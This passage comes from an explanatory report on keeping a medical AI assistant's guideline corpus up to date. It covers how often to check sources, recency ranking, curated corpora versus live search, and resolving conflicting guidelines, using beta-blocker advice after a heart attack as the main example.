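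A model can also give outdated answers from a current corpus. When Zeng and colleagues gave models both the old recommendation and the new evidence, even the strongest left out part of the revision in more than a fifth of its answers. The small model they studied most closely was less likely to include the whole revision when the new recommendation was long. The calculated share is therefore closer to a minimum for wrong answers than to an estimate of them.

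### Deciding what to check most often

Software can compare an issuer's page with the stored copy every night at little cost. Finding evidence that the issuer has not yet considered takes a specialist's time, which an operator has to ration.

Search engines have a similar problem because they can't constantly revisit every web page. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) reports that visiting all pages equally often is close to optimal if every page matters equally. If some pages matter more, the best schedule depends on how fast each page changes. According to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020), the best schedule can differ greatly from both visiting pages equally often and visiting them in proportion to how fast they change.

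A simple version of the problem gives a usable rule for an assistant. Let $w$ be the number of questions a year that depend on a recommendation, multiplied by the harm an outdated answer would do. If the outdated share is small, waiting for the next check costs about $wrT/2$ a year. If each check costs $c$, a year of checks costs $c/T$. The total is lowest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{wr}}$$

Because of the square root, a topic that changes 25 times as fast as another should be checked five times as often. If users also ask about it four times as often, it should be checked ten times as often.

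The rule fails for information that changes so fast that any stored copy is soon wrong. The crawling research found that the best schedule often skips such pages because visits to other pages are more useful. An assistant shouldn't serve a copy that isn't being updated, so for information such as current drug shortages, it is better to send the user to the live page than to store a copy.

Nobody can estimate harm precisely enough to calculate a separate interval for each recommendation, and three tiers are easier to run. The intervals below are suggestions, and the last column applies the model to the copy lag alone.

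| Tier | Example | Compare with the source | Finish processing within | Specialist looks for newer evidence | Outdated through copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Drugs for a new infection | Daily | 2 days | Monthly | 0.7% at $r=1$ |
| Ordinary | First drug for type 2 diabetes | Weekly | 7 days | Quarterly | 0.2% at $r=0.08$ |
| Slow | Goal-setting in stroke rehabilitation | Quarterly | 30 days | Yearly | 0.6% at $r=0.03$ |

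The slow example is from the Australian stroke guideline, where the topic of goal-setting gained no new studies between 2017 and the survey by Turner and colleagues. For such topics, one expert in that survey proposed replacing regular searches with something that takes less work, a quarterly message asking the group's members whether a recommendation needs an update. An operator could send the same message to its specialty editors.

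To place a recommendation in a tier, an operator can use the factors in NICE's *Appendix O*, which sets out how the institute chooses its monitoring methods. These factors include how many updates a topic has already had, how much uncertainty the panel left unresolved, and whether fast-moving research or national policy drives the advice. The operator can also check the assistant's logs to see how often users ask about the recommendation. Tiers need regular review because a single large trial programme can make the evidence on a slow-moving topic start changing quickly.

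### Events that can't wait for the next check

Tiers work well for changes that come at a roughly predictable rate, but poorly for rare and dangerous ones. Advice on a drug's safety in pregnancy might stay the same for ten years and then change overnight. A schedule based on its average rate of change would rarely check it, so the operator also needs event triggers that start work immediately.

| Event | Where the signal comes from | What the operator does the same day |
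|---|---|---|
| Retraction of a study behind the advice | Retraction databases | Adds a notice and asks an editor whether the advice still stands |
| Drug-safety warning | The medicines regulator | Adds the warning, or blocks the advice if following it could cause serious harm |
| Licence change or withdrawal of a drug | The regulator or manufacturer | Blocks advice to prescribe the drug for a use that is no longer allowed |
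| Pivotal trial | Alerts from journals and trial registries | Adds a notice with a link and leaves the advice in place |

The operator's editors don't write recommendations, so they respond to a pivotal trial by adding a notice. The Australian COVID-19 guideline handled new results on hydroxychloroquine in much the same way. A trial would count as pivotal if it met the size and journal criteria that Shojania and colleagues used.

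Changes in law or policy should also trigger updates, as they do for NICE. McFarlane and colleagues list NICE's triggers for COVID-19 guidelines, which also include real-world data showing that the disease has changed in a way that markedly affects hospital admissions or deaths.

Websites can announce changes through site maps and automatic notifications, which *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) treats as helpful but unreliable guides for deciding when to fetch a page again. An alert may concern a trivial edit, and a real change may produce no alert, so checks triggered by alerts should supplement the scheduled checks without replacing them.

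For the most dangerous changes, the operator needs a way to block the old text before a replacement exists. If an assistant gets a question ten times a day and the new advice takes 29 days to process, it will give the dangerous answer about 290 times before then. Blocking the text takes minutes, and the operator should put a short notice in its place, as with withdrawn advice. This notice should explain why the advice is suspended and whom to ask.

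Blocking can also withhold valid advice that patients need. Each block should have a review deadline and should normally require a notice from a regulator or the issuer, not a single paper. An operator who had changed the corpus because of the hydroxychloroquine paper that *The Lancet* retracted in 2020 would soon have had to change it back.

### Ranking by recency

Many systems skip all this work and simply favour newer documents. A common method, a half-life score, adds a bonus that shrinks as a document ages. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses

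$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{similarity}+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the time in which the bonus halves, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of similarity. By default, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $h$ is 14 days.

Grofsky tested this on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, checking for each of five topics whether the newest relevant description appeared in the top ten results. Similarity alone never achieved this. The default settings succeeded for two topics and a heavier weight on recency succeeded for three, but the heavier weight also cut the share of relevant results in the top ten from 84% to 68%. On a second collection, of computer log-ins, the default settings failed completely and only settings tuned to that collection worked. Five topics are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but the need for tuning is a practical obstacle for a corpus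 that covers dozens of specialties.

Recency scoring also penalizes old medical advice, much of which is still valid. With a half-life of five years, about the median lifespan of a NICE guideline, and $\alpha$ at 0.7, a ten-year-old recommendation needs a similarity score 0.32 higher than a new document to rank above it, even if nothing has replaced it. With the default half-life of 14 days, everything older than a few months gets almost no recency bonus, so the score can't separate the 2015 and 2022 versions of the same guideline.

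Larger tests confirm that simply favouring the newest passages can reduce accuracy. In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) put 897 questions about news events to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered 45.0% correctly when the search ranked passages by similarity and 38.1% when the search favoured the newest. Ranking passages by how close they were to the date the question was about raised accuracy to 48.8% when the researchers supplied the correct date, but only to 45.9% when software had to extract the date from the question.

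The same team found that no single rate of ageing suited all clinical facts. In the records of 100 patients, searches for past diagnoses worked best with no age penalty, while searches for laboratory results needed the strongest one. In a worked example from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a single 90-day shelf life ranks blood pressure readings more than three months old above a cancer patient's genetic mutation, which is permanent and bears directly on treatment.

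Using different rates for different kinds of advice would help, but an average rate can't show whether a particular recommendation has been replaced. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, the top five results still had a nearly 50% chance of including an outdated text after time was added to the ranking. The date-aware re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested had similar limits.

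An operator who adds a recency bonus before a language model re-ranks the results may favour new documents more than intended, because the model can favour them too. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) reports that seven language models, used as re-rankers, moved passages up the list when the researchers gave them newer, invented dates without changing the text. The average date of the top half of the results moved forward by four to 15 months.

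The date a system receives a text is the least reliable date of all. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) gave a system statements about 130 software changes in which a new value replaced an old one, with all the old statements first and all the new ones after. Plain retrieval answered 62% of the questions about current values correctly. Sorting by arrival time nearly eliminated answers with the old value, but the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions and accuracy fell to 51%, probably because the newest statements were often about something else. A system that recorded which value had replaced which answered 98.5% correctly.

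Yadav then fed in the old statements again, as happens when a crawler fetches an old file a second time. The system treated them as new changes, and its accuracy fell to 10.8%. A rule that a retired value can't return restored accuracy to 97.7%, but it would also reject a real return to an earlier policy. A system can't tell a reread file from a real reversal by order of arrival alone, because in both cases it receives the old value, the new value and then the old value again.

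The experiment used a small model, and Yadav tested the rule on the same cases that had revealed the failure, but the argument about arrival order holds for any model. If someone downloads the 2022 PDF of NICE's diabetes guideline tomorrow, a medical corpus must not treat its advice as current just because it arrived last. Only a statement from the issuer that one recommendation replaces another can change which advice is current, and the corpus already has a field for that statement.

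Once a filter on validity intervals has removed advice that has been replaced, a recency bonus mostly demotes older recommendations that are still sound. The bonus is more useful for material that no issuer replaces, such as journal articles, and for choosing between passages that match a question about equally well.

### Curated corpus or live web search

Live web search removes much of the delay in updating stored copies, since the assistant looks for the current page whenever somebody asks. But it also has to choose good pages from everything online, and the evidence suggests that this difficulty often outweighs the benefit of fresher text.

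Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, tested models on 130 questions about American neurology guidelines. GPT-4o answered 87% correctly with a fixed store of the guidelines. A Llama model with web search answered 67% correctly, not significantly more than GPT-4o without documents (60%). The comparison favours the store, because it contained exactly the guidelines behind the questions and the two systems used different models. As expected, the model with web search tended to answer better on newer guidelines, while GPT-4o without documents did worse.

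A follow-up study separated the effect of the sources from that of the model. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, put the same 130 questions to three versions of the search assistant Perplexity. Each version searched either the whole web or only the two sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists rated the answers without knowing which setting had produced them.

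| System | Whole web | Two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which searches an index of medical literature, answered 82% of the questions correctly. For the basic Sonar model, citing at least one non-professional source, such as a news site or blog, halved the odds of a better rating. Restricting the search to two sites also roughly halved how often repeated answers to the same question got different ratings. In the two stronger models, the restriction mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones and hardly reduced the share that was plainly wrong. The researchers wrote the questions from guidelines hosted on those two sites, so an operator with a less obvious list of sites should expect a smaller gain.

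In the outdated-share model, 1% of recommendations on an ordinary topic are outdated, given monthly checks and a 29-day processing lag. An assistant that always found the current text would avoid that 1%, whereas restricting the sources raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points. On a fast-moving topic, about 11% of recommendations are outdated, so live search may be worth its errors there. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two sets of figures measure different things.

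Evidence on recent changes supports the same conclusion. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that web search helped much less than supplying the right guidance directly, and Guan and colleagues found no consistent gain from the search tools they tried. The index that Lewis and colleagues built also outperformed a web search limited to NICE's site, so even with a good list of sites, the search itself can still go wrong. Although it had six conditions, the Long COVID study by DiGiacomo and colleagues is less conclusive than it may appear, because its overall comparison required access to the retrieved passages and therefore excluded web search.

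A model can also fail to use the right page when a live search returns it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after their training. The models often answered from the short previews in the search results without opening the pages, which was associated with more outdated answers and more citations that did not support the answer. A preview of a guideline page may show only its title and publication date, while the revised recommendation is several screens down.

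The two approaches can be combined. For recommendations in the fast tier, the software can fetch the issuer's page from its known address when a question arrives and compare the relevant text with the stored record. If they match, the assistant answers from the corpus. Otherwise, it withholds the stored advice, links to the issuer's page and alerts an editor. Editors still choose the sources, and the assistant stops giving old advice sooner, even if the full update takes another week. No published study has tested this combination, and it works only for issuers whose pages have stable addresses and text that software can compare.

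## What should the assistant do when its sources disagree?

An up-to-date corpus can still contain contradictory advice. In December 2026, American guidelines still give their strongest recommendation to beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload, for everyone who has had a heart attack. Australia's guideline advises doctors to consider withholding them from many of the same patients. Neither country has withdrawn its advice, so a filter on validity intervals passes both texts to the model.

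### Why sources disagree

The right response depends on the reason for the disagreement, as Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. They collected 458 questions, retrieved about nine web pages for each, and had annotators sort the questions into five types, each with its own proper response:

- no conflict (161 questions): answer directly, without hedging;
- complementary information (115): combine the answers, which differ but can all be true;
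- conflicting opinions or research outcomes (115): describe the debate neutrally;
- outdated information (62): give the up-to-date answer;
- misinformation (5): ignore the false source.

To separate complementary from conflicting answers, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once.

Medicine needs finer distinctions, because the same type of disagreement can call for different actions. One example below depends on the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. Doctors call 50% or more "preserved" and 40% to 49% "mildly reduced".

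| Medical disagreement | Example | Closest general type | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced advice | Metformin alone, or metformin plus an SGLT-2 inhibitor | Outdated information | Give the current advice |
| Different patients | Beta-blockers help after a heart attack if the ejection fraction is mildly reduced, but apparently not if it is preserved | Complementary information | Match the patient, or ask for the missing fact |
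| Different jurisdictions | Breast screening starts at 40 in American advice and at 50 in England | Complementary information | Give the advice for the user's country |
| Trials that truly differ | One trial shows a benefit and a similar one shows none | Conflicting research outcomes | Report the combined evidence and its certainty |
| Different value judgements | Two panels weigh the same trial differently | Conflicting opinions | Explain which judgement differs |

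The same two documents can represent different kinds of disagreement in different places. In their experiments on outdated documents, Ahmed and colleagues used advice on beta-blockers for heart attack patients whose hearts still pump normally as an example of advice that had been reversed. The advice they treated as outdated is still in force in the United States.

### How guideline panels handle disagreement

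Inconsistent results are one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering the certainty of evidence. A panel compares the estimates, checks whether their confidence intervals overlap, and calculates how much they vary beyond chance. It then looks for an explanation, such as different patients, doses or outcomes. If patient groups explain the difference, the panel can write a separate recommendation for each. If nothing explains it, the panel keeps one estimate and rates the certainty lower.

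For example, two trials, REBOOT in Spain and Italy and BETAMI-DANBLOCK in Norway and Denmark, randomly assigned heart attack patients with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fractions to take a beta-blocker or not. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* reports that among the 5,574 patients in BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 14.2% of those assigned the drug died or had a serious cardiovascular event, compared with 16.3% of those not assigned it. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.98), where a value below 1 favours the drug. In REBOOT it was 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22).

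Panels often summarise such variation with a statistic called I²:

$$Q=\sum_i w_i(\theta_i-\hat\theta)^2,\qquad I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

Here $k$ is the number of studies, $\theta_i$ is the logarithm of study $i$'s hazard ratio, and the weights are those used to pool the e-cigarette trials. For these two trials, $Q$ is about 3.7 and I² is 73%, which suggests that most of the variation is not due to chance. But I² is very imprecise with only two trials, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time.

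*Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* offers several explanations for why BETAMI-DANBLOCK and REBOOT disagreed. BETAMI-DANBLOCK had more patients with mildly reduced ejection fractions and higher event rates, and its patients took less of the other protective drugs. The difference in ejection fractions is a weak explanation, since about 15% of patients in BETAMI-DANBLOCK and 12% in REBOOT had mildly reduced ones. The trials also counted different events. BETAMI-DANBLOCK included strokes, dangerous heart rhythms and unplanned procedures to reopen arteries, while REBOOT counted only deaths, heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure.

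The trial teams then combined individual patient records from several trials, used the same outcome for all of them, and analysed the two ranges of ejection fraction separately. Among 1,885 patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, 11% of those on beta-blockers died or had a heart attack or heart failure, compared with 14% of the others (hazard ratio 0.75, 0.58 to 0.97). The American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025) reports no reduction among 17,801 patients with a preserved ejection fraction (hazard ratio 0.97, 0.87 to 1.07).

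These results justify separate advice for the two groups, although the boundary between them may not be as sharp as a 50% cutoff. Chance would produce a difference this large between the two hazard ratios about 7% of the time, and a patient who measures 49% on one scan can measure 51% on the next.

Two panels can agree on every effect of a treatment and still reach different recommendations because one gives more weight to side effects. To decide what to recommend, a panel can use GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework, a form on which it records its judgement on questions such as how large the benefits and harms are, how much patients value each outcome, what the treatment costs, and whether it is fair, acceptable and feasible.

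That may have happened with REDUCE-AMI, a 2024 trial in patients with preserved ejection fractions in which beta-blockers did not reduce deaths or heart attacks. The American panel acknowledged the trial in its 2025 guideline but kept its recommendation, as Jernberg (2026) notes in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*. The Australian panel changed its recommendation. REDUCE-AMI was designed to detect a 25% reduction in risk, so a cautious panel could argue that it might have missed a smaller benefit.

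If a panel has recorded its judgements, an assistant can quote the one that differs. If it hasn't, the assistant should say that the panel gave no reason, because a model asked to explain a disagreement can easily invent a reason.

### Can software tell what kind of conflict it has?

Models do well when the prompt states the type of conflict. Cattan and colleagues gave six models the search results with an ordinary prompt, and 59% to 68% of the answers handled the conflict in the way appropriate to its type. Adding the correct type to the prompt raised this by 24 percentage points on average. The answers to the ordinary prompt were already accurate by the usual measures, with at least 90% of their factual sentences supported by the sources.

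Genuine disagreement was the hardest type of conflict. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only 36.2% of those questions properly. When it failed, it had typically presented only one side or strongly favoured one. When it had to name the type of conflict itself before answering, the figure rose to 73.3%. An automatic judge graded the answers and matched human judgements in 89 of 100 checked cases.

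Naming the type is difficult, however, and the best model in that study got it right for 65.3% of the questions. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 typed decision models on the same benchmark. These models choose among fixed options and return a probability for each, without writing text. They named the right type for 50% to 67% of 406 questions, at a small fraction of the cost of a language model. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70%. For eight of the 11 models, sending Gemini only the quarter of questions on which the decision model was least confident gave results statistically tied with using Gemini for every question.

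The test also shows why an assistant can't rely on such a classifier to identify replaced advice. Removing every publication date, or adding a ranking by date, made no significant difference in any of 22 tests. Khatri and colleagues think the models recognise old text from its content, such as the words "former" or "as of". An old guideline was written as current advice, so it contains no such words about itself.

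Misinformation was even harder to detect. The team took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and, for each, changed one source so that it contained a wrong answer. The classifiers flagged between 7% and 67% of these errors, depending on the model.

Better typing may also improve answers less than the 24-point gain suggests. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment from question to finished answer, an ordinary prompt already scored 87.9%. Predicted types raised this to 91.6% and correct types to 95.3%. Under a second automatic judge, only the correct types helped.

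### Software that weighs the sources

Other systems go further and choose between the sources, or decide that they can't.

| System | Tested on | Main result | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictRAG | Three sets of general questions | 5 to 6 points more correct answers than the best alternative | The newest source wins if the conflict is about time |
| META-RAG | Medical exam questions | 1 to 7 points above the same model without documents | Newer articles get a bonus |
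| CLEAR | Ten question sets, eight of them medical | Large gains for a small model, little for a stronger one on exams | Recency contributes to a quality label |
| EvidentialRAG | Three sets of general questions | Fewer invented claims on ambiguous questions | None in its evidence scores |

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five retrieved documents in pairs. A small classifier decides whether each pair conflicts and passes uncertain pairs to a language model. If the conflict is about time, the system puts the newest document first. If it is a matter of opinion, the system presents all the views. For factual conflicts, a language model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the others. The system gives more weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most, and authority (0.31) and recency (0.25) received the highest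 weights. In 200 factual conflicts, this method chose the source that people had judged correct 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly.

The five criteria don't include the patient's country. A judgement of relevance might take it into account, but in a weighted score, recency can offset poor relevance.

*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) imitates a meta-analysis. It retrieves 15 medical articles and scores each on its publication type, its date, and a language model's assessment of its methods. The model also labels each article as supporting or opposing every possible answer. The software then calculates how much each article adds to the disagreement and removes the outliers, unless their methods score well. Finally, it compares the patients, treatments and outcomes in each article with those in the question.

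The exception for outliers matters because a filter that valued agreement alone would have thrown out the large 2004 trial of albumin, which contradicted the smaller trials before it. GRADE keeps a discordant study and lowers the certainty rating if nobody can explain the difference, so the reader learns that the evidence is mixed. META-RAG removes some of the disagreement before the documents reach the model. Its gains over using no documents were modest, between 1.4 and 6.5 points, and on a few hundred questions much of that could be chance.

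Wang, Zhao and Chen's *CLEAR* (2026) deals more directly with conflict between old and new sources. The model answers each question three times, once from memory, once from a fixed collection of medical texts and once from a web search. A checking step compares the answers and decides whether to keep one, accept the web's version or search again. Two safeguards apply if memory and the fixed collection agree but the web does not. An "override guard" accepts the web answer only if its evidence is credible, addresses the disagreement, clearly supports the new conclusion and explains why the other answer is less appropriate. A "challenge audit" reopens a decision to keep the old answer if the web evidence is strong.

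An assistant would face this pattern just after a guideline changes, because the model's memory and a stale corpus would both contain the old advice. Their agreement would not be evidence that the advice still holds. CLEAR can correct for this only if the audit works, and the tests didn't include replaced advice.

Tests of CLEAR show that web search needs supervision. On questions in the style of the American licensing exam, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 92.4% from memory, 87.8% with web search alone and 92.7% with CLEAR. Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, gained 11.3 points on specialist board exams with the best version of CLEAR. Its gain of 13.7 points on written patient cases is less convincing, because the search found the original case report behind 62.5% of the diagnosis questions and 77.6% of the treatment questions. However, on a benchmark of realistic health conversations, the standard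 version of CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.24.

EvidentialRAG is the only one of the four that can refuse to choose. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use a small language model to extract the claim in each passage and give it an evidence score. The score becomes a degree of belief and a degree of uncertainty:

$$b_j=\frac{e_j}{S},\qquad u=\frac{M}{S},\qquad S=M+\sum_j e_j$$

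Here $e_j$ is the evidence for claim $j$ and $M$ is the number of competing claims. If one passage supports giving a drug and another opposes it, both with an evidence score of 8, each passage gives its own claim a belief of 0.8 and leaves an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The classical way of combining evidence discards this conflict and rescales what remains, which leaves an uncertainty of 11%. EvidentialRAG can instead count the conflict as uncertainty, which raises the total uncertainty to as much as 68%. Depending on the result, the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

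On ambiguous questions from a general benchmark, an estimated 34.8% of the system's answers contained invented content, compared with 45.3% for an existing method that corrects poor retrieval. But the calculation treats passages as independent evidence, so two copies of the same outdated guideline, each with a belief of 0.8, would produce a combined belief of 0.96. An old guideline and its replacement would also look like a serious scientific dispute, so before the calculation the operator has to remove copies and advice that has been replaced.

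OpenEvidence, the medical assistant for doctors, shows users how strong the evidence behind an answer is. In July 2026 it launched EvidenceGrade, which adapts GRADE to rate the supporting literature in real time (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The company says this extends grading to thousands of everyday questions that no expert panel has appraised. These are its own claims, and they don't establish how often its grades match a panel's.

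Showing a grade for each paper should help a doctor tell a small observational study from a large randomised trial. But GRADE rates all the evidence on one outcome, so a grade for a single paper means something different from a GRADE rating. A paper can also keep a high grade after a newer guideline has replaced the advice based on it.

### Why single rules fail

"The newest source wins" is the easiest rule to program, but it gives no answer in the beta-blocker case. Researchers presented REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK in the same congress session, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research* (2025), and the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed them back to back. If the assistant looks beyond the trials, the newest document might be an opinion article such as Jernberg's, which calls for a change in the guidelines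 but has no authority to change them.

A rule that the highest authority wins would ignore that article, but it gives no way to rank American, European and Australian cardiologists. It also means the answer changes only when the issuer updates its guidance. The ACC/AHA (2025) guideline on heart attacks, from the two main American heart organisations, rests on a literature search from July 2023 to April 2024. Of the 17,801 patients in the pooled analysis, 68% come from the REBOOT, BETAMI and DANBLOCK trials, which reported more than a year after that search ended.

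When sources disagree, an assistant should apply its criteria in a fixed order instead of combining authority and recency in one score. In a combined score, a high value on one criterion can hide a failure on another, and some failures should rule a source out. For example, advice for a different kind of patient is wrong for the patient in question, however recent or authoritative it is.

### An ordered rule

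The rule proposed below draws on the practice of guideline panels and the experiments above, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Keep only the sources that fit the patient and the place.
2. Remove advice that its issuer has withdrawn or replaced.
3. Let no other text override a recommendation unless its issuer is entitled to replace it.
4. Where estimates of the same effect differ, prefer the one with the higher certainty.
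5. If two sources are still equal, prefer the one with the later evidence cut-off date.
6. If the disagreement remains, state both positions and why they differ.
7. If choosing the wrong one could cause serious harm, refer the user to a clinician.

Each step has cases in which a literal reading goes wrong.

Filtering sources by place could hide a safety warning. If the American regulator warns that a drug damages the liver, an assistant in England should still report it, because evidence about what a drug does to the body is relevant everywhere, even though recommendations are not. The assistant also needs to know about the patient, so if a question about beta-blockers leaves out the ejection fraction, it should ask. The records can be wrong too. NICE's *Update information* for its heart attack guideline describes the 2020 review of how long to give beta-blockers as covering people with reduced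 ejection fractions, but the review question in NICE's *Acute coronary syndromes* (2020) concerns adults without reduced ejection fractions. An operator that filled in the population field from the summary would attach the advice to the wrong patients.

An assistant that removes withdrawn advice can lose advice that is still valid. NICE merged some of its COVID-19 recommendations into other guidelines, so the old records ended but the advice still applied. The assistant has to follow the replaced-by link before it concludes that no advice exists.

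Which source has authority depends on the decision. National guidelines usually outrank a hospital protocol, but a hospital may rightly choose a different antibiotic because local bacteria resist the usual one. The issuer field should therefore record which decisions a national body leaves to hospitals. Authority determines only which recommendation is in force, so the assistant should still report a large new trial that contradicts that recommendation.

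An assistant that prefers more certain findings can leave harms out of its answer. If it kept only the most certain finding of the e-cigarette review, it would report that the devices help people quit smoking but omit the uncertainty about serious harms. The assistant can use certainty to choose between two estimates of the same outcome, but its answer still has to cover the other outcomes that matter.

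The assistant should judge how recent a source is by the date of its literature search, not its publication date. For example, a review published in December 2024 after an October search would contain newer evidence than the American guideline published in February 2025. A recent search adds little if it found nothing new, so the assistant should use recency only to choose between sources that are otherwise equal.

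The answer should begin with the recommendation that applies to the user, then give the strongest evidence against it. Just stating both positions can create false balance. A blog post that opposes a guideline should not count as a second position, and the earlier steps should have removed it. Listing five countries' advice is also of little use to a doctor who works in one of them.

Almost any medical answer could harm somebody, so if the assistant referred people whenever harm was possible, it would do so nearly every time and referral would lose its value. It should refer only when the remaining positions lead to different actions and the wrong action could cause serious harm. Emergencies are an exception, so a patient who mentions chest pain while asking about a tablet needs urgent help before the assistant compares any guidelines.

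### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Suppose a family doctor in the United States asks in December 2026 whether a 62-year-old patient should stay on a beta-blocker. The patient had a heart attack three months ago and received a stent, a small tube that holds the artery open. The patient has an ejection fraction of 58% and no heart failure, angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply), high blood pressure or rhythm disorder.

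Current guidelines differ for such a patient. The American guideline gives beta-blockers a class I recommendation for everyone after a heart attack, while the European one gives them class IIa, meaning doctors should consider them, when the ejection fraction is 50% or more, according to the British Cardiovascular Society's *B-blockers in patients post MI with preserved EF*. The limbic's *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* reports that the Australian guideline suggests that doctors consider withholding them from patients with preserved heart function whose arteries have been reopened and who receive the best other drugs.

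AAFP's *Are Beta-Blockers Always Beneficial After a Myocardial Infarction?* reports that another American guideline, on long-term coronary disease, limits long-term beta-blocker use to people with heart failure, a heart attack in the past year or another reason to take the drug. In England, NICE, as quoted by Primary Care Notebook, advises against offering a beta-blocker more than 12 months after a heart attack to people without heart failure or a reduced ejection fraction, unless they have another reason to take it.

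The table shows what the rule does with each source.

| Source | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| American heart attack guideline, 2025 | Fits the patient and is in force, so the answer begins with it |
| American guideline on long-term disease | Agrees for now, but matters again 12 months after the heart attack |
| European, Australian and English guidelines | Don't govern care in the United States, so at most they provide context |
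| Pooled analysis, mildly reduced ejection fraction | Covers different patients |
| Pooled analysis, preserved ejection fraction | Fits the patient and provides the best estimate of the effect |
| REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK | Already part of the pooled analyses, so counting them again would count patients twice |
| Jernberg's article | Explains the evidence but can't replace a guideline |

In the second step, an editor has to close the American societies' previous heart attack guidelines, from 2013 and 2014, because software that searched the new ACC/AHA guideline's abstract for replacement wording might leave them open. The abstract describes the new guideline as one that "incorporates new evidence since" those documents, and uses "retire and replace" only for a 2016 update on clot-preventing drugs.

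The pooled analysis then provides the more certain evidence. The traditional case for beta-blockers comes mainly from trials run more than four decades ago, when patients had neither stents nor modern drugs, so under GRADE the evidence is indirect for a patient treated today. The newer trials also have a weakness, since patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. Jernberg argues that this is unlikely to have affected outcomes such as death and heart attack, though he worked on REDUCE-AMI, one of the pooled trials.

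Recency never comes into play. What remains is a recommendation in force and stronger evidence against it, and the reason for the difference is clear from the dates. A good answer would run roughly as follows:

> The 2025 American guideline recommends a beta-blocker for all patients after a heart attack, based on a literature search that ended in April 2024. A later pooled analysis of 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50% showed no reduction in deaths, heart attacks or heart failure with beta-blockers. The guideline has not changed. A patient with no other reason to take the drug could discuss with the cardiologist whether to continue it, but should not stop it suddenly.

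The referral is justified because the two positions lead to different actions, and stopping a beta-blocker abruptly can cause angina or another heart attack in people with coronary disease.

Small changes to the question alter the answer. If the patient's ejection fraction were 45%, the American guideline and the pooled evidence would agree, and the assistant could recommend the drug. If the original patient were in Australia, the guideline and the evidence would also agree, but they would support considering going without it.

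For a user in Germany, the assistant would lead with the European class IIa advice. The American College of Cardiology's *ESC Releases New Guidelines For Cardiac Rehab, CKD and HF* (2026) lists the guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) issued in August 2026, and none covers heart attacks. Two days later, speakers at the society's congress were still debating the question, and one argued the case for ESC's *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (2026).

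If the doctor asks again a year later, different evidence applies. The American guideline on long-term disease no longer supports beta-blockers for this patient. Drug Topics' *Low-Risk Patients With Previous Myocardial Infarction Could Stop Beta-Blockers After 1 Year* (2026) reports that a trial called SMART-DECISION showed that stable, low-risk patients can stop the drug after a year without doing measurably worse. A French trial, ABYSS, failed to show this in 2024, but it also counted hospital stays for any cardiovascular reason. The assistant should mention both trials and explain this difference. Because the answer changes 12 months after the heart attack, the population field has to include the time since the heart attack as well as the ejection fraction.

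## How can an operator tell whether answers are still current?

An assistant can give outdated answers even with a well-kept corpus, because the model may follow old text or leave out part of the new. The operator therefore has to check the assistant's answers, both before each change to the corpus goes live and afterwards, on the questions people actually ask.

### Testing each change

Suppose the operator is about to add NICE's 2026 diabetes advice. To test the model, the operator asks it which drug to prescribe first for a newly diagnosed patient, using eight versions of the prompt. Each version contains the old recommendation, the new one, both or neither, and the question is dated either before or after the change on 18 February 2026. The design combines two experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, one on outdated documents and one on question dates.

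| Text in the prompt | Right answer on 1 February 2026 | Right answer on 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old only | Metformin alone | No current advice found, or the new advice |
| New only | No advice found for that date | Modified-release metformin plus an SGLT-2 inhibitor |
| Both | Metformin alone | Modified-release metformin plus an SGLT-2 inhibitor |
| Neither | No advice found | No advice found |

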